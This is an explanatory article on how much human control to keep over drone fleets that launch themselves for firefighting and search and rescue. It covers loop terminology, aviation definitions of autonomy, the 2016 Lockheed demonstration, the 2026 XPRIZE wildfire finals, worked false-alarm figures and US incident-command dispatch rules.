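# Human control of drones that launch themselves and work together in firefighting and search and rescue

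## Self-dispatching drones and the human's place in their decisions

Fire and rescue services use drones to find fires, map their edges, search for missing people and, more rarely, drop water, foam or retardant. *Robots to the Rescue*, a 2017 feature in Air & Space Magazine, describes early cases, when drones mainly carried cameras and other sensors. In May 2013 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police used a small drone with infrared sensors to find a car accident victim in Saskatchewan. In 2015 a 75-pound Textron drone watched a fire near Tepee Springs, Idaho, for 18 hours a day over five days. Rafi Yoeli, an Israeli drone builder, complained to the magazine that such aircraft only took pictures of a disaster: "You can't actually do anything about it."

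In cases like these, a person decided that something was wrong and sent the drone. People also did most of the flying. As late as 2020, *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* described emergency responders as steering drones by hand or loading a list of waypoints before take-off.

In self-dispatch, software launches a drone or fleet towards an incident without a person ordering that launch. The software might be responding to a smoke camera, a heat sensor or an emergency call. This saves time because nobody has to read the alarm and find a pilot first, but it also removes a human check. A firefighter who orders a launch has usually judged that the alarm is real, that a drone would help and that the sky is clear enough to send one. Without that order, each of those judgements has to come from software, from a rule that people wrote beforehand, or from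 someone watching a screen. Most systems in service still need a person to start the mission.

Several people can have authority over one flight. Aviation law holds the remote pilot responsible for it. *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*, a guidance page from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), distinguishes the pilot from the drone operator, which may be the company that employs the pilot. A fire service would be the operator in the same way. The incident commander is in charge of all resources at an emergency. On an American wildland fire, this "fire boss" also controls the restricted airspace above the flames, according to Air & Space Magazine.

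*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the main European rulebook for drone flights, treats a flight as within visual line of sight if the remote pilot can keep the aircraft in continuous view with the naked eye. All other flights are beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A drone that leaves an unattended box for a fire several kilometres away will almost certainly fly BVLOS. Flights in drone as first responder programmes, which send a drone from a fixed station to an emergency call, usually ahead of the crew, are often BVLOS too. These programmes can look like self-dispatch, but they are not if a person orders each launch.

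### The six decisions

Between the first alarm and the flight home, a mission contains six decisions that a person or software could make.

| Decision | In a wildfire | In a search for a missing person |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a signal as an incident | A tower camera picks up a grey smudge on a ridge: smoke or dust? | A walker has not come home by dark: lost or late? |
| Launch | Send a drone now, or wait for a second camera? | Send a drone tonight, or wait for the ground team? |
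| Enter the airspace over it | Fly in while a helicopter is dropping water, or hold outside? | Cross the valley that a rescue helicopter is using? |
| Divide the work | Which drone maps the eastern edge, and which checks a new hot spot? | Which drone follows the river, and which takes the woods? |
| Act on the scene | Release water on a hot spot near a house? | Drop a flotation device to someone in a river? |
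| Stop or leave | Break off because a ground crew has arrived underneath? | Keep tracking the person, or go home before the battery runs out? |

The harm from a mistaken launch depends on the drone's task. Acar and Baydemir (2026), in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression*, warn that a thermal camera may register sun-heated rock or metal as a high-temperature anomaly. If software launches a camera drone at a warm rock, the service has probably wasted a battery charge. If it sends the only drone carrying water, a real fire may go untreated.

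A drone can do harm even when its software has found the right target. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) gives the example of a swimmer whom a boat crew is about to reach. A flotation device landing at that moment could get in the crew's way, and the drone's picture of the swimmer might not reveal this risk.

Drones may also have to decide whether to return home. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe a case that came out of talks with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard. Drones normally fly back when their batteries run low. On this mission, the software would turn off that behaviour if a drone had found the victim and no other help was near, so that the drone would land on the water and serve as a beacon. A person might have good reasons to turn the automatic return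 back on.

The table shows a simple mission. In a long mission, the fleet launches only once or twice but may divide the work and act dozens of times. Requiring a person to approve every decision is therefore a very small burden at launch but a large one later on.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for a person's role comes from the engineering of remotely controlled machines. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to a diagram by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues. The diagram shows a circuit of sensors and motors that could run by itself, with an extension through which a human "in the loop" monitors, operates or reprograms it.

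Three terms describe a person's role in a system's decisions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve a given decision before carrying it out. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can veto or override the decision. With the human out of the loop, no person approves the decision or can intervene in time.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines "in the loop" and "on the loop" causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default and the human could still prevent, modify or override it. A human is in the loop if the decision cannot take effect without their endorsement, however routine the endorsement has become. So a drone that holds its water until a firefighter taps "approve" has a human in the loop, even if the firefighter taps every time without looking.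 The label describes only how the decision process is set up, whereas meaningful human control requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its acts trace back to people who answer for them.

An operator with a veto also needs a way to use it. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) lists the requirements for a good on-the-loop design: clear indications of how confident the software is, alerts that escalate in steps, and a way to intervene that does not demand constant attention.

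The human's role also depends on timing. Acar and Baydemir put the delay between capturing an image and notifying a responder at under one second with onboard processing and a cellular link, and at 5 to 15 seconds with satellite links and remote computing. If the drones take off the moment the notification arrives, the duty officer can call them back but has no say over the launch, and so is out of the loop for that decision. A thirty-second hold before take-off would put the officer on the loop by allowing time to cancel the launch.

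*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes the far end of the scale, where the system often both detects the need for action and acts. Its example is Microsoft software that reads data from machines and dispatches repair technicians. This closely resembles self-dispatch in form, but a technician who finds nothing wrong with a machine can recognize the false alarm and leave, while a drone fleet needs software to do this. The paper also sets conditions for such systems, including very high reliability and a predictable setting, so a wildfire seems poorly suited to them.

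None of these labels fits a whole fleet. The definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* makes a human on the loop "with respect to a decision process", and one mission contains several of those. The river search that Agrawal and colleagues modelled for DroneResponse, a system they were developing with firefighters and other responders, shows how mixed the result can be:

1. Firefighters mark the stretch of river and activate the drones, which fly their assigned search patterns.
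2. When one drone's vision software detects a victim with confidence above a set threshold, the drone raises an alert and starts tracking by itself.
3. A "drone commander", who supervises the aircraft, looks at the images and confirms both the victim and the tracking.
4. The incident commander confirms the sighting and sends the rescue boat.

The paper describes this as a human-on-the-loop system, which is accurate for the tracking, but people are in the loop for sending the boat. Supervisors can also change the autonomy setting mid-mission. At a lower setting, the software must wait for confirmation before it tracks anyone, and a supervisor might choose this in weather that the vision model was not suitably trained for. The team based this design on interviews, workshops and early field tests, but the design does not establish that a drone commander with several aircraft would check the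 images well.

By the same logic, a fleet can launch without approval but still need approval to drop suppressant. Acar and Baydemir want human intervention to be "granular rather than binary", so that releasing suppressant can require a person's approval while routine fleet actions proceed without continuous input.

Three kinds of system show how much human control can vary. When a pilot flies a drone by hand, a human is in the loop for all six decisions. When a firefighter sends a fleet to a chosen point, a human is in the loop for treating the signal as an incident and for launching the drones, and typically on the loop for the flying and the division of work. When a sensor starts the fleet, a human is at most on the loop for the launch, and is out of the loop if nobody can refuse the launch in time. The fleet may still need a firefighter's approval before it drops anything.

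*Humanwashing* objects to the spread of this "loop" language. A robot's commands have effects that feed back to it, which forms a loop a person can join. A decision system takes in information from many sources, and its output does not routinely return to each of them. The objection has some force here, because "on the loop" describes supervision of a drone's flight more reliably than supervision of the alarm that started it. A remote pilot who overrides a drone sees it turn, but someone who supervises the software that distinguishes smoke from dust may see only the alarms it raises, and has no obvious way to notice a fire it dismissed.

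### Automatic and autonomous

Engineers ordinarily call a machine automatic if it follows fixed rules and autonomous if it chooses among options. A drone that takes off whenever a sensor passes a set temperature, then flies a stored route, is automatic. One that compares three alarms and selects which to visit is autonomous. An automatic drone can dispatch itself using a rule about as simple as a thermostat's.

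In rough terms, EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) defines an automatic drone as one that flies routes its operator set beforehand, with a remote pilot who must step in when something unforeseen happens. It defines an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen events and needs no pilot to fly safely. EASA bars autonomous drones from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, but permits them in the two stricter categories.

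In the law behind that guidance, the European Commission instead defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The definition does not depend on whether the aircraft uses artificial intelligence or makes choices. Guidance on the same definition from the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, adds that an operation is automatic, not autonomous, if the aircraft follows programmed instructions while the pilot can still intervene. A drone that flies home by itself after a lost link (a break in its radio connection) does not count as autonomous either, because it is carrying out a programmed emergency procedure. Outside Europe, *autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, reproduces a 2011 definition by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the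 United Nations aviation body. It defines an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight.

Under the European definition, a fleet that could launch itself, pick its fire and share out the work would not be autonomous so long as a remote pilot could take over. Read literally, the definition would still cover a simple drone flying a fixed route if no pilot could take over. A manufacturer that advertises an "autonomous" fleet and a regulator that says it isn't autonomous may therefore both be right, because they are using the word in different senses.

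### The 2016 demonstration

An often-repeated early example of aircraft fighting a fire together dates from 8 November 2016, when Lockheed Martin and its subsidiary Sikorsky flew four aircraft at Griffiss International Airport in Rome, New York. sUAS News' *Collaborative drone firefighting* gives the short version, in which a small quadcopter named Indago found hot spots and "directed" an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter to drop water on them.

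According to Lockheed Martin's own press release, *Human-Machine Teams* (2016), the Indago relayed the hot spots to an operator, who directed the K-MAX. The helicopter then fetched water from a pond and dropped it by itself. A forerunner two years earlier worked the same way. *Unmanned team of K-Max helicopter and Indago quadrotor demonstrates firefighting capability* (2014) reports that the K-MAX dropped more than 24,000 pounds of water in an hour after an operator had received the Indago's data.

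Defense One's *A Team of Drones Pulls Off a (Staged) Search-and-Rescue Mission* (2016) reports that the Indago was under remote control and the K-MAX had a remote pilot. The company had staged the fire, so nobody had to work out whether it was real. The aircraft exchanged data more directly in the rescue that followed. SARA, a converted Sikorsky S-76 helicopter, used information from the K-MAX to scan the ground and find a safe place to land. SARA still carried a crew at the time to satisfy federal rules, though Air & Space Magazine remarked that they had little to do.

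The magazine also wrote that the aircraft needed only a little human help, mostly to transmit or confirm coordinates. Confirming coordinates takes little effort, but it determines where the water lands, so a person still chose the target in the demonstration while the hauling was automated. The aircraft did not dispatch itself, and as of the magazine's 2017 account, no uncrewed K-MAX had fought a real wildfire.

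### Human authority and machine tasks in 2026

A decade later, Acar and Baydemir recommend keeping much of that arrangement. In their review, people set the mission's intent, approve high-consequence choices, can override the machines, and remain accountable. Machines handle perception, navigation and local planning, check whether a drop has worked, fall back to safe behaviour when something fails, and report exceptions. An operator would give orders such as "verify this hotspot" and leave the steering to the aircraft. The software would alert the operator mainly when its confidence drops, its sensors give conflicting readings, communication degrades or the aircraft nears a safety boundary.

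Under the proposed scheme, hard safety limits, such as exclusion zones around firefighters and a minimum energy reserve for the flight home, would override both the software's plans and any unsafe human command. A drone could therefore refuse an order, and the system would have to log and explain the refusal.

People can also exercise their authority long before the fire. Take a drone that has found several ignition points and carries enough water for one. The review offers a conceptual score for ranking them:

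Priority = expected risk reduction × probability of success − risk to the aircraft − opportunity cost

The paper cautions against treating this as a universal formula. "Risk reduction" could mean protecting lives, an evacuation road, houses or a valuable forest, and someone has to decide how much each counts. If the incident commander sets those weights, the ranking follows the commander's intent. If a programmer set them the previous winter, a person still made the decision, but without having seen this fire.

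Researchers recommend the split, but the field evidence for it is limited. Acar and Baydemir find that sensing and image recognition are already in substantial operational use, while autonomous intervention and coordination among several machines are still mostly at the research stage. Only a minority of the field studies they cite report more than 10 flight hours or 30 days of deployment.

Launch is the hardest of the six decisions to place in their scheme. Sending a camera drone into an empty valley looks like a routine action that software could take while a person watches. The same take-off beside a working helicopter is high-risk and should wait for approval. The software has to distinguish between these situations before it can determine whether approval is needed.

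## How a drone fleet decides to launch

A fleet that dispatches itself turns a signal into a launch order in up to five steps. A sensor, a caller or a warning agency supplies the signal. Software scores how strongly the signal resembles an emergency, then compares the score with a threshold. A second source of information then confirms or rejects the alarm. If the alarm is confirmed, the software sends the launch order. Simple systems skip some of these steps. For example, a drone triggered by temperature alone has no separate confirmation.

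### From signal to launch order

The signal determines how early the chain can start. Dryad Networks, a German company, places solar-powered gas sensors in forests. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, tested Dryad's system in Alaska in June 2026. According to its *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), the sensors detect combustion gases from a smouldering fire well before flames develop. The gas reading doesn't give the fire's exact location, so Dryad then sends a drone with an infrared camera to find it.

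Cameras need visible smoke or heat, but they show the direction of the fire. AURA Foresight, a British and Australian team in the same competition, put cameras on boom lifts. Its software estimates the fire's position by projecting a line from the camera through the smoke to a digital model of the terrain, then refines the estimate by triangulation.

An emergency call already reflects a human judgement, because somebody saw something and thought it worth reporting. The caller may still give the wrong location, and several callers may report the same fire from different roads. For an earthquake or tsunami alert, a national agency makes the judgement before the signal reaches the fleet.

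For cameras, the score usually comes from an image-recognition model. University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* describes one that students trained on 40,000 images to separate dangerous fires from harmless ones. Thermal cameras then confirmed the model's detections. A score of 0.9 from such a model doesn't mean a 90% chance of fire. If half of the training images contained fires, the scores may be far too high above a forest where almost no images show fire.

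People choose the launch threshold, generally long before the alarm. A lower threshold catches more fires but raises more false alarms. A chief might approve in advance the launch of camera drones at any score above 0.6 on days of high fire danger, if no crewed aircraft is nearby. This pre-authorisation may matter legally as well as practically, because under American incident rules, human crews are not supposed to send themselves to a fire.

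A fire service can place people at several points in the chain:

- Before the season, someone sets the thresholds and lists the planned burns that the software should ignore.
- When an alarm passes the threshold, a duty officer can look at the image or ring someone nearby before the launch.
- After the software has issued the order, a short hold lets the officer cancel it.
- During the flight, a remote pilot can recall the drone.
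- Before a drop, the drone can wait for someone to approve the target.

### How many launches meet a fire

The value of each check depends on how rare fires are. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a sensor network raises 5 false alarms a day, that 0.2 real fires start each day (one every five days), and that the sensors detect 95% of those fires. The network then raises 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 true alarms a day. The share of alarms with a fire behind them is:

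0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 5) ≈ 3.7%

If the fleet launches at every alarm, only about 4% of its launches are to real fires, even though the sensors detect 95% of fires.

Now suppose that the first launch is a scout drone with a camera, and that its software passes 95% of the real fires and 5% of the false alarms. Each day 0.1805 real fires and 0.25 false alarms get through. The share of real fires among them rises to 0.1805 ÷ 0.4305, or about 42%. A person who then looked at the scout's pictures might pass 98% of the real fires and 10% of the remaining false alarms. Over a year with 73 fires, the results would look like this:

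| What the fleet acts on | Real fires reached | False alarms acted on | Share that are real | Fires missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alarm alone | 69 | 1,825 | 4% | 4 |
| Alarm confirmed by a scout | 66 | 91 | 42% | 7 |
| Alarm confirmed by a scout and a person | 65 | 9 | 88% | 8 |

Every check misses a few real fires. In this example, the scout raises the number missed from four to seven but avoids more than 1,700 unnecessary drops.

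Whether a 4% or 42% chance of a real fire is high enough to act on depends on what the fleet is about to do. Acting is worthwhile if the chance exceeds C ÷ (C + B), where C is the loss from acting on a false alarm and B is the gain from acting on a real one. If a wasted camera flight loses 1 unit and an early look at a real fire gains 50, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, so the camera should fly on the sensor alarm alone. For a drop, the loss from a mistake could equal the gain from a success, perhaps because people are standing underneath or the fleet carries only one load. The break-even chance is then 50%, and the scout's 42% is too low.

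So a service can reasonably let software launch a camera on weak evidence, if the airspace is clear, and require a person to approve the drop. This also makes better use of the person's attention, because they would judge about 157 pictures a year, or three a week, instead of the roughly 1,900 alarms, nearly all false, that they would face if they had to approve every scout launch.

However, wasted camera flights make the scout unavailable for other alarms. If each flight occupies it for 40 minutes, including recharging, the alarms in this example would keep it busy for about three and a half hours a day. If a fire started during those hours, the fleet would have to send another drone or wait until the scout was ready.

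The calculation also assumes that the scout's errors are independent of the sensor's errors. They may not be, because a sun-heated rock that sets off a thermal camera on a tower may well set off one on a drone too. If the scout passes 25% of the false alarms instead of 5%, with everything else unchanged, the share of real fires among confirmed alarms falls from 42% to about 13%. A second look through a different kind of sensor is therefore more useful than another look through the same kind.

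The share of real alarms also changes through the year. If a lightning storm starts five fires in one day and the number of false alarms stays at five, about 49% of the sensor alarms will be real, before scouts rule out any false ones. An incident commander could reasonably relax the confirmation rule for that day. Software could do the same based on a weather forecast, but someone would need to have approved the relaxed rule beforehand.

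### What a minute of checking costs

The fire grows during each check. If it spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area is proportional to the square of the time since ignition. A one-minute check that delays the drop from minute nine to minute ten lets the fire's area grow by about 23%, since (10 ÷ 9)² ≈ 1.23.

One minute of growth from minute two would multiply the area by 2.25, but the fire is so small then that the later minute adds almost four times as much ground. Real fires don't follow the formula exactly. A smouldering fire may barely grow for some time, and wind or a steep slope can speed up the spread.

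The size of the drone's load matters more than the percentage increase in the fire's size. XPRIZE's description of Dryad's approach notes that a drone can extinguish an incipient fire but not an established one. If the drone carries enough to put out a fire 50% larger, a 23% increase only burns some more vegetation. If its load was barely sufficient for the original fire, the check may let the fire grow beyond what the drone can put out, so that a crew is needed.

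Some checks can be made while the drone is in flight, so they don't delay the response to a real fire. A drone flying at 15 metres a second takes 200 seconds to cover 3 kilometres. In that time, a duty officer can take a minute to look at the tower camera's image and recall the drone if the smoke turns out to be dust.

A fleet could save more time by sending the suppression drone with the scout, so that it arrives as the person finishes looking at the scout's picture. But with the invented figures above, the heavier aircraft would fly about 1,900 times a year to reach 66 fires the scout had confirmed. A service might accept that many flights near a town in a dry August but not in a wet spring.

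### The XPRIZE finals in Alaska

The main test of the whole process, from detection to suppression, without human intervention took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. XPRIZE (2026) challenged teams to find and completely suppress a high-risk fire within 10 minutes of ignition, anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres, without disturbing nearby decoy fires. Each team had to watch the area for eight hours, during which the organisers could ignite up to three fires.

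XPRIZE gives the area as 1,000 square kilometres in its rules summary, finalists' book and awards announcement. Smaller figures may come from *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), a press release from the sponsor PG&E that compares the area to San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose combined. Together, those cities have roughly 730 square kilometres of land.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in ten minutes. From a single base in the middle of a square of 1,000 square kilometres, it could reach less than half of the area in that time, even if the sensors detected the fire instantly and nobody checked anything before launch. Teams therefore needed equipment spread across the landscape or aircraft already in the air. XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* had said that they could deploy technology in the test area beforehand.

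Because of the decoys, the software also had to work out whether anyone wanted a fire put out, a problem missing from the false-alarm example. *How to win an XPRIZE* (2026), a report from the site by the journalist Omar Mouallem, describes the decoys as barbecues and campfires. These are real fires, so a combustion sensor should react to them, and temperature alone may not show whether a fire is unwanted. In ordinary use, a fire service could help by giving the software its list of planned burns or by phoning the campsite.

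XPRIZE named five finalists in January 2026, after testing 13 semifinalists in the field. The number of teams then changed several times, so accounts of the finals give different numbers. FireSwarm Solutions, a Canadian company, and Data Blanket, an American one, dropped out, and AURA Foresight rejoined when a place opened. That left four teams, the number given by the University of Sheffield, one of AURA's partners. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between high school students and drone companies, then withdrew hours before its test. XPRIZE's recap lists the three remaining teams: Anduril, Dryad and AURA Foresight.

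Their chains differed mostly in how they confirmed a fire:

| Team | First signal | Confirmation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared sensors on a tower, plus aircraft already on patrol | Software combines the detections, and the responding drone checks the position on its way | The nearest Ghost-X drone drops balls of fire retardant |
| Dryad | Gas sensors in the forest | An observation drone looks with an infrared camera | A second drone drops liquid suppressant |
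| AURA Foresight | Cameras on boom lifts | A small drone uses thermal imaging, a laser rangefinder and image recognition | Software coordinates a group of larger drones |

Anduril, an American defence company, launched its patrol aircraft before any fire had started. The ten minutes therefore don't include take-off, but the aircraft have to stay in the air for hours. Dryad and AURA launched a scout after an alarm, as in the worked example.

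None of the chains worked smoothly enough to win. Mouallem reports that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two fires and had less than two hours of its trial left. In the control tent, the company was struggling to reconcile conflicting observations from its machines. The judges said it could withdraw, demonstrate only the suppression drones, or try once more, and it chose to try again.

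Dryad Networks says its drones took off and hit their target. In a press release, *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026), the company reports that its sensors detected and verified the target fire in "12 minutes or less" and that the system ignored any decoys. The limit was ten minutes for the entire task, including putting the fire out. In an earlier announcement (Dryad Networks, 2026), the company said the drones had "located and attacked" the fire. The company does not claim in either release that the drones extinguished it within the limit.

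AURA joined only weeks before the finals and relied largely on commercial drones. In its award citation, XPRIZE credits AURA with autonomous, persistent detection that met a ten-minute limit, but not with suppressing the fire.

The foundation gave Anduril first place and $1.2 million, Dryad $800,000 and AURA $500,000. Anduril also received a $1 million bonus prize for rapid and precise detection. The bonus is surprising because Anduril missed its first two fires, and it suggests that the judges saw much better performance later in the trial or in the sensors as a whole. Nobody won the grand prize, for which the rules had set aside $3.5 million in this track.

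A win would have been only limited evidence of reliability. A system that finds only half of all fires has a one-in-eight chance of finding three in a row. Eight hours is also a short time for counting false alarms. If a network averages five a day and they arrive at random, it has about a 19% chance of producing none in eight hours. A fire service would need weeks of records from its own forest, including days of dust, fog and farm smoke, to get reliable numbers for the calculation above.

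The finals showed that software can connect an alarm to a launch and a drop outdoors, though how quickly is less certain. The products companies sell do less. Dryad Networks has made more than 40,000 gas sensors and recently delivered 10,000 to France and more than 7,000 to Italy, but it plans operational pilots of its drones for 2027 and commercial sales for 2028. Seneca, a Californian company that builds foam-dropping drones, had used them only on prescribed burns with its own staff in support by November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026).

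### People at a test without human intervention

XPRIZE's phrase "without human intervention" described only the machines' task, and many people worked around them. The Alaska Center for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration, a drone test centre at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, managed the surrounding airspace. University volunteers lit the decoys and stood nearby to put out any fire that the machines missed. XPRIZE's technical lead, Kevin Marriott, passed messages between the judges, the teams and the aviation-safety staff.

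People had also limited what the drones could do before the tests began. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, did not approve Wildfire Quest's original suppressant capsule, which ruled out that way of making a drop weeks or days before any software could have chosen it. The team instead improvised bags released through a trapdoor.

The published accounts identify who managed the airspace and who would put out a missed fire, but not anyone who could abort a flight. It is therefore unclear whether the people in the control tents were on the loop or out of the loop for the launch and the drop.

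Someone could still be watching Dryad's drones with the power to veto, even though the company says they operate with "no human operator in the loop." A fire service considering such a fleet would need to ask who, if anyone, has that veto, and how many seconds they have between the alert appearing on screen and the drones releasing suppressant.

The volunteers in Nenana limited the harm a missed fire could do. When Anduril's system missed one, they were already standing beside it. In a remote forest with nobody nearby, a missed fire might burn until a passing pilot or another sensor noticed it. A fire service that replaced its lookouts with a self-dispatching fleet would also lose this protection.

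### Launches on emergency calls and tsunami warnings

Docks that launch drones in response to emergency calls receive the signal from the dispatch centre's software. In a typical drone-as-first-responder programme, an officer or remote pilot still reads the call and orders the flight. In the United States, these flights often operate under a waiver of the ordinary flight rules.

If software gave the order instead, it could follow a list of call types, launching for a reported building fire but holding off when a caller reports only a smell of smoke. The call-taker who chose the code for the call type would in effect launch the drone, perhaps without knowing it. Because a hurried or cautious choice of code could affect whether a drone launched, call-takers would need to know which codes launch drones and have a way to cancel a launch.

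In 2022 Sendai, a coastal city in north-eastern Japan, put into service drones that take off when J-Alert, the national warning system, transmits a tsunami warning. The drones broadcast evacuation messages along the shore. The Japan Meteorological Agency decides whether to issue the warning, and the city decided in advance that a warning should launch the drones, so nobody at the dock has to confirm the emergency again.

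Self-dispatch is much easier to justify here than for a water drop. The warning to leave has already gone out, so a drone that repeats it adds little harm if the warning is mistaken. Waiting for approval could use up minutes that people on the beach need to get away. Without the drone, a crew with loudspeakers may have to drive towards the sea, and people who did that work in the 2011 tsunami were among the dead.

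## Who may send a resource to an emergency

Sendai's drones can launch themselves because the city decided in advance that a tsunami warning should launch them. At most emergencies, someone in charge asks for help and a dispatch centre sends it. In the United States, the rules for this come from the Incident Command System, a standard structure of roles and reporting lines that other countries have copied. It is part of the National Incident Management System, a doctrine that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) first published in 2004 and last revised in 2017. FEMA applies the doctrine to incidents from traffic accidents to major disasters. FEMA's training course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* traces the doctrine to a Californian firefighting system of the 1970s.

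### From request to release

A "resource" in this system can be a person, crew, vehicle or aircraft. None is supposed to turn up unless someone with authority has asked for it.

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which writes common standards for American fire agencies, applies this process to drone crews. Its main drone standard is PMS 515, which NWCG (2024) published as *Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations*. NWCG (2025) added a standard for the pilots, *Incident Position Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Pilot*. Together they take a crew through these steps:

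1. The incident commander, or a senior member of the commander's team, asks for a drone.
2. The crew obtains a resource order before it sets out.
3. On arrival, the crew checks in and confirms its chain of command.
4. The crew and its supervisor agree where and when to fly and what information the incident needs.
5. When the incident no longer needs the drone, the crew checks out and reports its status to its home unit.

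Unity of command means that each person reports to only one designated supervisor. According to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, this prevents confusion from conflicting instructions. A self-dispatching fleet would need equally clear supervision. If the incident commander and a control room in another city can both redirect the drones, one may send them to the eastern edge of a fire while the other calls them back.

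Span of control is the number of subordinates one supervisor directs. FEMA's 2017 doctrine recommends one supervisor for every five subordinates, but supervisors can adjust this ratio to the task and its dangers. Older guidance gave a range of three to seven subordinates.

These numbers don't limit the size of a drone fleet. If one pilot controls twenty drones, the pilot's supervisor still has only one subordinate. The incident would comply with the guideline even if the pilot were overwhelmed, so a service needs a separate limit on how many drones each pilot may supervise.

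### Why responders should not send themselves

Emergency services also use the term "self-dispatch" for people who go to an incident without an order. Arlington County's after-action report on the 11 September 2001 attack on the Pentagon treated this as a serious problem. It found that people and units who went straight to the site without permission complicated command, increased the risk to the assigned responders and made it harder to account for everyone.

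If part of a damaged building collapses, the commander needs to know who was inside. A firefighter who never checked in isn't on the list, so rescuers might not look for them. Uninvited vehicles can also block the road that ambulances need, and two crews may search the same floor while nobody searches the one above. While an uninvited crew is away, its own district is without its fire engine.

Some of these reasons are much weaker for a drone. Nobody should risk their life to find a missing quadcopter, and drones don't take up space on the road. Two camera drones that photograph the same ridge waste little except battery charge.

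Accountability still matters, because a missing drone can stop other aircraft from working. If a crew loses control of a drone or contact with it, NWCG tells responders to clear the affected airspace, suspend air operations there, and wait for as long as the drone's fuel or battery could last. That is up to 20 minutes for the smallest multirotor drones in NWCG's classification, but 6 to 14 hours for the largest fixed-wing ones. If nobody at the fire knew the drone was coming, responders may not know how long to wait.

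Congestion can be a problem in the air as well as on the road. NWCG's *UAS Incursions* defines an incursion as a "non-participating" drone that enters restricted airspace around an incident or interferes with the work there. Managers may suspend their own flights until the drone has left and they are confident it won't return. A neighbouring fire service's drone could count as an incursion if nobody had made it part of the response. A helicopter pilot who meets it has no way to know that it is there to help.

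The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* warns firefighters that outside drone operators may have permission to fly beyond visual line of sight under a temporary flight restriction and still come into conflict with emergency aircraft.

The strongest argument for letting a drone send itself is that it may leave before there is an incident commander to ask. People who self-dispatch usually go to an emergency that others are already managing, but a drone responding to a gas sensor may be heading for a fire that nobody has reported. It could still encounter a passing aircraft in those first minutes, and once a crew arrives and takes command, the usual objections to self-dispatch apply.

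### What the wildfire standards require

Under PMS 515, the pilot needs the approval of the incident commander or someone the commander has designated, as well as an airspace authorisation. The pilot must also coordinate by radio with anyone else in the air:

| Situation over the fire | What the drone pilot must do |
|---|---|
| An aerial supervisor, who manages the airspace, is present | Obtain clearance before take-off |
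| Other aircraft are present, but no aerial supervisor | Contact their pilots and agree how to stay apart |
| No aircraft are present | Check with dispatch and the incident commander, then broadcast a call to anyone who may be approaching |
| An aircraft approaches while the drone is flying | Answer its call and coordinate with its pilot |

These duties apply well beyond the fire itself. Every wildland fire has a Fire Traffic Area with a radius of 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres). This covers roughly 1,550 square kilometres, more than the whole XPRIZE test area in Alaska, so a drone stationed near a fire will usually take off inside the Fire Traffic Area. NWCG's *Airspace Coordination* requires a drone that needs clearance to stay on the ground until its pilot has "received and understood" the clearance.

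Getting clearance needn't take long. NWCG's sample exchange for one small drone has seven short transmissions, which would take perhaps 40 seconds on a quiet channel. Ten drones asking separately would need almost seven minutes. One request for the whole group would be much faster, if the aerial supervisor were willing to clear ten aircraft at once, but NWCG provides no sample call for a fleet.

Radio contact matters because small drones are hard to detect in any other way. NWCG notes that the two smallest types carry neither transponders nor equipment that broadcasts their position. *Standards for Airspace Coordination* (NWCG, 2026) describes "see and avoid" as the basic principle of collision prevention in visual flight and says that drones make this harder. NIFC's *Wildland Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Information and Mission Procedures* therefore assures flight crews that drone personnel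 also follow the Fire Traffic Area rules.

A self-launched drone might be the first aircraft to reach a fire. If no aerial supervisor is there, the first aircraft has to establish the Fire Traffic Area protocol. So the pilot of a drone sent to take pictures could become the first point of contact for an arriving helicopter. Software could broadcast the drone's position in a synthetic voice, but it would also have to understand the helicopter pilot's reply and act on it.

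The April 2024 edition of PMS 515 has no rules for drones that launch themselves or for one pilot supervising a fleet. It allows some automation after launch, such as a drone returning automatically when its battery runs low. The 2025 pilot standard also calls for training in automated flight planning and execution.

Several drones flying together are mentioned only for aerial ignition, in which drones drop small burning spheres to start controlled fires. NWCG reports that crews have used multiple drones on burns of more than 1,000 acres, which shortens the job and reduces each pilot's fatigue. On a wildfire, however, an ignition operation is close to the opposite of a fleet with one distant supervisor. It needs at least two remote pilots, and a firing boss stands beside the pilot at the controls and can point to places on the screen.

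No rule covers self-launch, but existing duties still apply. Someone has to obtain the incident commander's approval, request clearance and answer the radio. A drone could comply if it stayed in its box while a duty pilot did these things, but launching at the alarm and informing people afterwards generally would not comply unless the commander's approval could be given before the incident began.

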